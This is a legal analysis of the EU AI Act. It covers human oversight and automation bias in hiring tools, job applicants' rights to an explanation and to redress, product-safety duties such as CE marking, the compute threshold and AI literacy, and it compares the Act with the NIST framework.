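Lasser-Chere and her co-authors have a more basic objection to Article 14. They argue that phrases such as "properly understand" and "correctly interpret" describe oversight as if one mind were understanding another, although nobody understands a network with billions of parameters the way they understand a colleague. When something goes wrong, people then blame the overseer's lack of vigilance instead of the missing safeguards. They also argue that a company can meet Article 15's requirement of consistent performance without mechanisms such as monitoring for changes in the data. The same worry applies to oversight. The software company could add a paragraph about automation bias to its instructions, and the employer could have recruiters sign that they had read it, which would give both companies a record to show an inspector.

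A 2026 amendment to Article 4 makes this worry more serious. The article used to require companies to ensure, to their best extent, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies now need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter duty in Article 26 to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, but does not yet apply.

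Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the people who use it. It does not require overseers to understand the system, but it does require the provider to deliver one that enables them to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", which need not include its inner workings. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat the provision on automation bias as only a duty to notify. They reject that reading because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. A provider that never checks whether its warning works has not met that standard.

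This is the more convincing reading of the text, but it makes the law depend on people who control only part of the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the causes of automation bias include workload, time pressure and lack of accountability. The employer controls these, but the explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider. They argue that Article 26 should oblige employers to deal with the causes within their control. A court could agree, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

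It is even harder to prove that a recruiter relied too much on the tool. One bad decision hardly ever shows this, and often nobody can say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a ranking as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Three of ten women and four of ten men reach the interview, so the ratio is 75%, below the threshold. The recruiter sees the figure and approves the list anyway. She may have trusted the tool blindly or had a good reason. The provider's threshold does not bind her, because discrimination law does not use a fixed one.

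Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require providers to plant known errors in trial rankings and report how many of them recruiters catch. That would give "effectively" a measurable meaning for the oversight of job applicant rankings, though not necessarily for the oversight of a highly capable model whose errors no overseer can recognise.

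Without such tests, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions. A recruiter who approved twenty names eleven seconds after opening the list would be easy to recognise. But remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who check the results. As long as a hiring tool's logs meet the general requirements of Article 12, the software company decides whether they record how long the recruiter looked at the list.

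## Explanation and redress for people affected by AI decisions

The applicant in three-hundredth place sees only a rejection, or hears nothing, whatever the tool's logs record about the recruiter. Under the Guidelines, explicability should give her an explanation, and accountability should give her a way to seek redress. The Guidelines state that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and they recommend traceability and audits for such cases. To obtain redress, the applicant would have to learn that software ranked her, find out why, challenge the result, and get somebody to correct it or compensate her. EU law covers each of these steps to some extent, but through several statutes with different conditions.

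### The applicant's rights under the AI Act

The dates in this table follow the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke.

| Article | Who benefits | What the person or organisation gets | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The employer, as deployer | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | The applicant | Notice that the employer uses a high-risk system on her | 2 December 2027 |
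| 50(1) | Anyone who deals directly with an AI system | Notice that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 85 | Any person or organisation | A chance to complain to the market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The applicant, under conditions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its wording; probably 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |

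Article 13 requires the software company to tell the employer how accurate the tool is, which known circumstances could endanger fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how well the tool performs for particular groups. The employer might learn that the tool is less reliable for people with foreign degrees, but Article 13 would not oblige either company to tell the applicant. The software company must also describe the tool's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". An employer that later has to explain a rejection depends on what the tool and its instructions provide. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that present explanations of individual decisions in an accessible form. It links the cards to Article 13 but suggests that they could also help with the explanations that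 affected people can demand.

The law firm Goodwin's notice *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that Article 50's disclosure duties apply whatever a system's risk category. If the employer interviews applicants through a chatbot, the applicant must be able to learn that she is talking to software. The ranking tool does not interact with her, so Article 50 gives her no notice of it. Article 26 will require notice, but according to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties for recruitment systems are not enforceable before December 2027.

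Article 86 comes closest to the principle of explicability. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, trace it to the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained such a right. Parliament's clause on general principles came from the same vote and disappeared in the negotiations, but the right to an explanation survived. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only right in the Act that belongs to affected people in the strict sense. It has three conditions:

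- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system on the Annex III list. Recital 171 speaks of decisions based "mainly" on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use of the output that can substantially influence the result.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, as a rejection for a job probably does.
- The person considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 refers to her own view, so she need not prove the harm before she asks.

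She also has to know that the employer used such a system. Wendehorst and Dorffner see a gap if the employer fails to tell her and she only suspects it. They think the employer should have to set out how it reached its decision where there are objective signs that it used one, including how common such tools are in the sector. This would help, but only if national courts accept the argument.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to hiring tools, because the 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. Employers will argue that until then they have no high-risk system whose decisions they must explain, and this is probably the better reading.

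Article 111, the exemption for systems already on the market, may postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86 much further, because it covers a system's "operators", which include deployers. A private employer that buys a ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without owing any applicant an explanation.

The Act also sets no specific fine for refusing an explanation. Member states have to decide on penalties, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think the states' duty to create one for such refusals depends on whether the remedies against the decision itself are strong enough. An applicant who sues over a missing explanation would have to show damage, which would mostly be a reduced chance of challenging the rejection.

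Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not require it to decide the applicant's case or tell her the outcome. The authority could order the software company to fix the tool without anyone looking at her CV again. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this counts as a remedy. Data protection law is stronger here, because a supervisory authority must tell the complainant about the progress or outcome of her complaint, and she can go to court if it does nothing.

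An equality body may be more useful to the applicant than the surveillance authority. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. The body could then find the selection rates, which the applicant has no right to see. But Article 77 also applies confidentiality rules to this information, so the body may learn that her suspicion is justified and not be free to give her the evidence.

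### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Data protection law already gives some applicants an explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Where the Regulation permits a solely automated decision, Article 22 generally lets the person demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. But the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out, and recitals are not binding. Scholars therefore argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), drawing on literature from around 2018, reports that many doubted such a right would be effective, because the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on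 automated processing.

The EU's Court of Justice answered much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, so the refusal made no sense to her. An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. She had to go to another court to enforce that decision, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

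The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the job applicant, this could mean learning that the tool had counted a five-year career break as missing experience, and that without the break she would have reached the interview.

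Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This matters for hiring, where the software company will probably regard the weights in its ranking formula as its main asset. An employer also faces a practical difficulty because it may have to get the information from its supplier, whereas Dun & Bradstreet ran the assessment itself.

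The ruling makes the content of Recital 71 binding through its interpretation of Article 15, so in this case moving a principle into a recital did not deprive it of all effect. But the right still applies only to decisions that count as automated, which may include a decisive ranking after the *SCHUFA* judgment. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, a trade press article, points out that a score used by a committee with real discretion remains outside Article 22. Better human review therefore weakens an applicant's claim to an explanation under data protection law.

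Article 86 was meant to cover such cases. Wendehorst and Dorffner write that its drafters deliberately made it wider than Article 22, although *SCHUFA* has since removed much of the need for it. If a committee seriously discussed an applicant's score, she probably has neither right until December 2027. She can still request a copy of her personal data, which should include the score but need not include the reasons for it.

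### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Individuals rarely have the time and expertise to use one, and the explanations that machine learning can produce may not match what the law requires. They put more trust in tools that do not depend on individual action, such as impact assessments and certification.

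*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) takes the criticism further, using the example of credit scoring. It calls for decisions that an organisation can justify, and objects that explaining the algorithm ignores the social setting of the decision. An explanation can be accurate without justifying the decision. An applicant who is told "Your career break lowered your score by nine points" learns what happened, but not why an employer should count a career break against a bookkeeper.

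An accurate explanation can also mislead. Suppose the tool gives six points for each year of relevant experience, 20 for a professional certificate and two for each word that the CV shares with the vacancy. The applicant scores 53 and the person in twentieth place scores 70. The employer could truthfully tell her that she would have reached the interview with three more years of experience, with the certificate, or with nine more words from the advertisement. It could give only the answer about experience, which sounds reasonable, and leave out the one about words, which would show that the tool rewards copying. Employers and rejected applicants usually have opposing interests, and Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that whoever provides the explanation can exploit this freedom in such cases.

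Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to tell a good explanation from an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) found in a small experiment that explanations without real content could produce about as much reported trust as real ones. If this also holds for rejected applicants, a duty to explain could reduce complaints without improving any decision.

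Explanations are also poor evidence of discrimination, which often shows up only when somebody compares groups of applicants. The applicant could not learn from the three answers above that the tool selects 45% of one group and 24% of another.

Explanations are still useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on them alone. The Austrian customer needed to know how the company had used her data before she could challenge a refusal that contradicted her good score. Explanations are good at exposing mistakes like this, or like a CV reader taking "2019–2024" for a single year. The Court's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" also makes it harder to give a convenient but false explanation, provided that an authority or court checks.

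The objection about justification applies less to Article 86 than to data protection law. Article 86 covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, so an employer should also have to give its own reasons where these mattered. But those reasons help the applicant only if some rule limits which ones are acceptable. The AI Act has few such rules, as Wendehorst and Dorffner observe, and whether a decision is lawful depends mostly on the law of the field in question. In consumer credit, the EU's 2023 directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances and bars them from using data from social networks, so a borrower who learns that her lender used her social media posts can identify a breach. Employers have no comparable list of relevant factors, so beyond discrimination and data protection law, a job applicant has little to check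 the explanation against.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make compensation easier to obtain. It would have changed how people prove their case but left national law to define fault and damage. Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant was at fault, that they suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. When an AI system is involved, they have to prove causation without being able to see how the system works.

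The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. First, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, if the claimant had shown that her claim was plausible and had tried to get the evidence herself. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty. Second, the court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's breach and the system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. The defendant could have tried to disprove the link.

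In its announcement, the Commission named discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as a case in which victims would benefit. If the software company had never examined its training data for bias, which Article 10 will require it to do, the applicant could have used a disclosure order to find this out, and might then not have had to prove exactly how the data affected her score. She would still have had to show that the ranking caused her a loss, which is hard for someone ranked three-hundredth, and that national law compensates that kind of loss.

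In February 2025 the European Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme. It said that it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the Council and would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission was cutting technology rules to improve competitiveness, not because of pressure from the United States. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty.

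The Commission's reason was partly a prediction, made while Parliament was still working on the text. Even so, the proposal would not have created a right to redress for unfair AI decisions. The loss of the proposal mainly affects people who already have a claim under national law but cannot prove it.

### Product liability from December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive was not withdrawn, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. The directive's evidence rules are much like those in the withdrawn proposal. Courts can order disclosure and can presume a defect or a causal link, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

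The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the destruction of data, except data used even partly for professional purposes. If an AI-controlled warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim compensation from the robot's manufacturer. But under Recital 24, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

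The job applicant therefore cannot claim lost wages from the software company under this directive, even if she proves that the tool discriminated against her. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to convince a court that the tool lacked the safety people may expect and that this caused her illness, and both would be hard to prove. EU law mostly does not give people harmed by a ranking the help with proof that it gives people injured by a machine.

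### What other laws restore

Other laws provide much of the lost redress for discrimination. The applicant can sue the employer under the employment directives, which also ease her burden of proof. The compensation may be small, because the directive on sex discrimination lets member states cap it if the employer proves that she would not have got the job even without discrimination. German law limits it in such cases to three months' pay. She can also claim for damage caused by a breach of data protection law, such as an unlawful automated rejection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that such damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness, but that claimants must prove they suffered it.

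Collective action helps less, because although consumer organisations can now enforce the AI Act through representative actions, a person applying for a job is not acting as a consumer. Delivery riders have stronger rights than job applicants. Under the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, a platform must explain automated decisions, give written reasons when it closes a rider's account, and review the decision if the rider asks. A borrower whom a lender assesses by automated means can ask for a human review under the consumer credit directive. EU legislators have therefore written explanation and review into binding law sector by sector, but not for recruitment.

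The Guidelines call for redress after any unjust adverse impact, whether or not the decision was illegal. That redress is lost where no other law forbids what happened. If the tool marks the applicant down for attending a little-known university, she may one day receive a complete and honest explanation, but she will have no grounds to sue unless the preference also disadvantages a legally protected group.

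## Legal obligations with no source in the ethics guidelines

A tool that ranks job applicants will have to carry a CE mark, as toys and lifts do, if it reaches the market after December 2027. The Guidelines do not require this mark, and it will not help an applicant whom the tool ranked low because of her university. Several other duties in the AI Act also have little connection with the Guidelines' seven requirements but still take companies time and money, so the length of the Act is a poor measure of how much ethics it contains.

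### A test for where a duty comes from

One can ask of any duty in the Act whether the Guidelines led to it. There are three possible answers:

- The duty states a principle directly. The Guidelines recommend much the same thing.
- The duty is a means to a principle. The Guidelines do not ask for it, but the Act's stated reason is an aim they share, and the duty would be pointless without that aim.
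- The duty comes from elsewhere, such as market integration, product safety law or copyright. It would make as much sense if nobody had written the Guidelines, and similar duties often bind companies whose products contain no AI.

The reasons below come from the recitals of the European Union's AI Act.

| Duty | Stated reason | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE marking and declaration of conformity (Articles 47 and 48) | "so that they can move freely within the internal market" (Recital 129) | Elsewhere: market integration and product safety law | High for the mark, lower for the declaration |
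| Authorised representative (Articles 22 and 54) | "to enable enforcement of this Regulation and create a level playing field" (Recital 82) | Elsewhere: product safety law | High |
| Registration in the EU database (Article 49) | "to increase the transparency towards the public" (Recital 131) | Means to transparency | Moderate |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | "to ensure a level playing field among providers" (Recital 106) | Elsewhere: copyright | High |
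| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | "to increase transparency on the data" (Recital 107) | Means to transparency, mainly for copyright holders | Low |
| Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations (Article 51) | Computation is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (Recital 111) | Means to safety | Moderate |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | To help people "make informed decisions regarding AI systems" (Recital 20) | States a principle directly | High |

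Recitals are imperfect evidence of motive. The EU could pass most of the Act only as a measure to improve the internal market, so its drafters had to give market reasons even where they cared more about rights. A phrase like "level playing field" therefore doesn't prove that nobody had an ethical aim. The evidence for a market motive is stronger when the same duty already exists for other products.

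### The product-safety model

The CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the authorised representative all belong to a model that the EU developed for physical goods. As *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts, the Council adopted a "new approach" to product rules in 1985, and a 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, strengthened the checks before and after sale. The model has four steps:

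1. Legislators write general requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child.
2. Standards organisations work out the technical detail.
3. The manufacturer checks its own product against the requirements, in some cases with an outside certifier called a notified body. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
4. The product can be sold in every member state, and market surveillance authorities look for faulty products among those already on sale.

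The 2008 decision justifies self-assessment on the ground that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority assesses each product before anyone may sell it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that much of the Commission's draft took its wording from the 2008 decision. The final text keeps this link to product law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that, under Article 74(1), market surveillance law treats every AI system within the Act's scope as a "product".

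The software company will go through the same steps with its tool for ranking job applicants. Recital 125 limits outside assessment of Annex III systems to biometrics, at least at first, because certifiers have experience with product safety but little with the risks these systems pose. The company therefore checks its own documentation and quality management, signs the declaration and adds a digital CE mark. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a heuristic, a shortcut for people who cannot check the system themselves. An employer who relies on the mark should know that the company awarded it to itself. The Guidelines did suggest certification, but by organisations that could attest to the public that a system is transparent, accountable and fair.

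The declaration is easier to trace to an ethical source because it helps with accountability. By signing it, the company takes responsibility for the tool's compliance, and it must keep the document available to the authorities for ten years. However, manufacturers of lifts sign similar declarations for reasons unrelated to AI ethics.

A German authority cannot easily inspect the files of a software company based in Toronto or make it answer letters. The company must therefore appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who holds the documents and deals with the authorities. This makes enforcement possible, but it would do so whatever the law's other requirements were.

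Registration is a less clear case. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Commission had modelled the database on the one for medical devices, and one of the Act's stated reasons for it is to help the authorities in their work. But the database is mostly public, and the company must upload the same instructions for use that the employer receives under Article 13. An applicant who finds out which tool ranked her could therefore read them, although no article gives her a right to receive them from either company. Registration may thus restore some of the transparency that Article 13 left out.

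Providers who claim that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, and is therefore not high-risk, must still register it. The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls this crucial for "market surveillance and public accountability" (Recital 22), but it removed two items from the registration entry: a short summary of the provider's grounds for the claim and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. A journalist can still see which of the Act's conditions for the exemption a provider relies on, for example that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but can no longer see why the provider thinks the system meets that condition.

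The market aim can also limit what member states do about ethics. Under Recital 1, the Act prevents them from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft covered all AI systems but placed duties on only a few. EU law might therefore stop a state from limiting the carbon footprint of the other systems, and the Act could deregulate more than it regulated. The final text leaves states more room. They may adopt rules that favour workers, and Recital 9 preserves national laws that are not specific to AI and pursue other legitimate aims. But providers would probably challenge a state that tried to enact Parliament's abandoned clause on general principles for all AI.

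### Copyright and training data

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy online works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the copyright holder has not reserved the right. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects such reservations, for example a website's instructions to automated programs not to copy it. The duty applies even if the provider trained the model outside the EU.

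This copyright duty has no source in the Guidelines. Their passage on audits discusses intellectual property, but as something companies need not always disclose. One could defend the duty as fairness to writers and artists, and Recital 105 acknowledges the difficulties these models create for them. But the legislators extended it to training abroad so that no provider could gain an advantage by following lower copyright standards than its competitors in the EU.

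The public summary of training data is harder to classify. According to Recital 107, it should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Under the Guidelines, developers should document the data behind a system's decisions so that others can trace errors. A summary could help a little with that, since it might show that a provider had copied a website where people post their CVs. But it describes the data in general terms, so the software company could not use it to find out whether the model had learned to favour certain surnames. The duty probably stems more from the interests of copyright holders than from the principle of transparency.

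### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach this threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. The count covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

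The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model and reduce the systemic risks, unless it can show that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold that are equally capable or influential, and change the threshold.

The Guidelines advise that safety measures should depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on what the system can do. They also advise developers to prepare and test these measures in advance where they foresee particularly high risks. The Guidelines do not mention computation, but counting operations suits this purpose because companies plan large training runs long beforehand and can estimate the total before they know what the model will be able to do. The presumption is therefore a means to safety, but the figure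 itself has no ethical justification, and a threshold twice as high would have served the same principle.

The number of operations is also only a rough guide to capability. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, that model can fall below the threshold. The legislators expected this and, in Recital 111, recommended that the Commission adjust the figure and add other indicators. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026) that only a few leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. Those developers train most of the models concerned, so the problem is more serious for outsiders who want to check a provider's figure.

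### AI literacy

The AI literacy duty, by contrast, has a clear source in the Guidelines, which recommend that "basic AI literacy should be fostered across society". Their section on human agency adds that users should have the knowledge and tools to make informed decisions about AI systems. Recital 20 of the Act repeats the aim of enabling informed decisions and applies it to affected people as well as companies.

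Article 4 was always narrower than its recital. It covers staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, so an employer that used AI in hiring had to consider the recruiter's training but not the applicant's understanding. The article was still unusually broad for this Act, because from February 2025 it applied to AI of every risk category, including a chatbot that a bakery used to answer emails.

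The 2026 amendment softened the duty from ensuring a sufficient level of AI literacy to supporting its development. An inspector could previously have asked whether the recruiter knew enough to use a ranking sensibly, but the employer can now answer by showing that it offered her a course.

In Recital 8 of the amendment, the legislators gave two reasons for the change. Companies had told them that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added costs, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators also wrote that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The Commission and the member states must now support companies' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

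The legislators weakened the duty to train staff for every company. Their concern about small firms is reasonable, because a bakery gains little from such a duty, but they could have kept the stricter version for companies whose AI affects other people's jobs, loans or benefits. The final text is a compromise, since the Commission had originally proposed that the authorities only encourage companies to train their staff. Even so, the amendment weakened the duty with the clearest source in the Guidelines and left the CE mark in place.

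### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The product-safety model also affects duties that do have an ethical source. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's proposal thereby equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. They object that developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer, make most of these judgments, while the people affected have no defined role. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing control, communication and accountability, so it cannot be established once and for all before a system goes on sale.

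They also reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, 38 of them mainly normative and 33 mainly empirical, and concluded that it was uncertain whether the Act would create well-founded trust. One difficulty is that experts and the public can perceive the same risk very differently. Another is that if people accept a technology's risks because they trust the institutions that regulate it, the Act needs the public's trust before it can create any.

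Laux and colleagues acknowledge that the legislators did not invent the language of acceptability. The Guidelines call for preventing "unacceptable harm" and ask developers to consider whether a system makes an unacceptable number of wrong predictions. But they also state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should develop or use the system in that form. The Act decides in advance that the practices it prohibits are unacceptable, while Article 9 leaves that judgment to the provider for everything else.

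The difference matters more for hiring than for lifts. A passenger who accepts a lift's small risk of failure also gets the ride. With the ranking tool, the employer saves fourteen hours of reading while the applicant bears the risk of an unfair rejection. The software company can conclude in its risk file that the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable without asking any applicant or explaining why the employer's saving justifies the applicant's risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even technical safety standards contain value judgments about acceptable risk, and they doubt that bodies with no experience of fundamental rights should make such judgments about rights. They also observe that the draft AI Act turned human oversight, which data protection law usually connects with dignity, into a way of reducing risk. Article 14 of the Act still treats it that way.

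Defenders of Article 9 can argue that every useful system carries some risk, so someone has to decide how much to tolerate, and it is better to do so in writing. That is a good reason to require the judgment, but not to leave it mainly to the seller. Under discrimination law, the employer has to justify the disadvantage to a court. The applicant can still rely on that law, so the legal system as a whole still addresses the ethical question, even though the AI Act replaces it with a narrower one.

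### Are these duties excessive?

The duties that come from elsewhere can also be defended on ethical grounds. Legal certainty protects people as well as companies, because nobody can rely on a right whose content is unclear. The Guidelines treat traceability as part of transparency, and authorities cannot trace a system if its provider has no address in the EU. Equal treatment of firms also makes ethical behaviour less costly for them. If every seller of ranking tools must examine its data for bias, a careful seller no longer loses customers to one that skips the work.

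This defence is strongest for traceability and weakest for equal treatment. The value of equal rules depends on how much they require. If they leave all competitors free to ignore the applicant, a "level playing field" protects the firms from each other but does nothing for her.

Raposo thinks the Act over-regulates, makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and has emphasised rights at the expense of innovation. She considers the 2026 amendment mostly cosmetic, because it postponed deadlines without fixing the design. The standards remain unfinished, and a single standard has to serve fields as different as health care and policing. Companies must reconcile the Act's assessment with those under other product laws, and few notified bodies can handle several regimes at once. She argues that rules this complicated do not protect rights better, because they favour companies with enough lawyers,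 money and time. She does praise one change, the new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, because it addresses a specific problem.

Her examples are better evidence that the rules are unclear and unfinished than that the duties are excessive. She does not show that the burden of examining training data or designing for human oversight outweighs the benefit. Two of the difficulties she raises do not affect the ranking tool, which needs no notified body and falls under no other product safety law. The amendment eases some of the burden on smaller firms, for example by letting all small and medium-sized companies, not only the smallest, set up simplified quality management.

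AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, takes the opposite view and regards the amendment as deregulation in the name of simplification. The organisations object that the Commission reopened the law before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. Yet they too wanted timely standards. The small software company has reason to want them as well, because it can follow the rules for a CE mark from a checklist but will need expensive advice to decide which measures against bias are "appropriate".

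## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave to each organisation

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover bias, but neither sets a figure for how much is too much. Under either one, a software company decides what fairness requires of its product, writes the decision down and acts on it.

### The NIST framework

In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the recommendations fall under four functions:

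- Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. It assigns responsibility for AI risks, trains its staff, keeps a list of its AI systems and collects feedback from outsiders.
- Map concerns one system in its setting. The organisation records the system's purpose, the people it may affect, the law that applies and the cost of errors. It should then know enough to decide whether to build or use the system at all.
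- Measure concerns evidence. The organisation chooses metrics, tests the system against them and keeps testing after release.
- Manage concerns action. The organisation ranks the risks, decides whether to go ahead and plans for things going wrong.

Each function has numbered categories and subcategories. NIST warns that these are not a checklist, and organisations can pick the ones that suit them, so two companies that both use the framework may have done very different amounts of work.

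The NIST framework expresses ethical values as seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system works reliably and as intended; is safe; withstands attacks and unexpected events; is open to scrutiny, with people accountable for it; lets its users understand how it works and what its output means; protects privacy; and is fair, with harmful bias "managed". NIST recommends that organisations build all seven into their policies, but the characteristics can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It says organisations should resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify the result.

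NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a bank deciding how much fraud it can absorb, but it suits hiring less well, because the company that sets the tolerance bears little of the risk. If the ranking tool wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses the job, and the software company probably never hears of it. NIST acknowledges that the remaining risk falls on users and affected people, and wants organisations to document it to inform end users, but the end user of the ranking tool is the recruiter, not the applicant.

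NIST could hardly have set a numerical risk tolerance, because it has no power over the companies that use the framework, and an error rate that is harmless in a spam filter may be intolerable in hiring. It refers organisations to existing law and sector rules, and where there are none it tells them to define a "reasonable" tolerance. It does say that an organisation should stop developing and using a system that is causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks until it can manage those risks, but an unfair job rejection would fall far below that threshold.

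In some respects the framework stays closer to the Guidelines than the AI Act does. It covers AI of every risk level and includes the question of whether AI is the right tool. NIST recommends that organisations collect feedback from people outside the development team on a system's effects on individuals and society, which Article 95 of the Act leaves to voluntary codes. NIST also takes a broad view of fairness, and writes that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair if disabled people cannot use it or if it worsens existing disparities. All of this is voluntary, however, and in 2023 NIST had no evidence that using the framework makes AI more trustworthy and left that evaluation for later.

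### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form, since an organisation that wants a certificate must do everything in its main clauses. But most of the clauses require the organisation to make a decision, and few of them limit what it may decide. The steps are roughly these:

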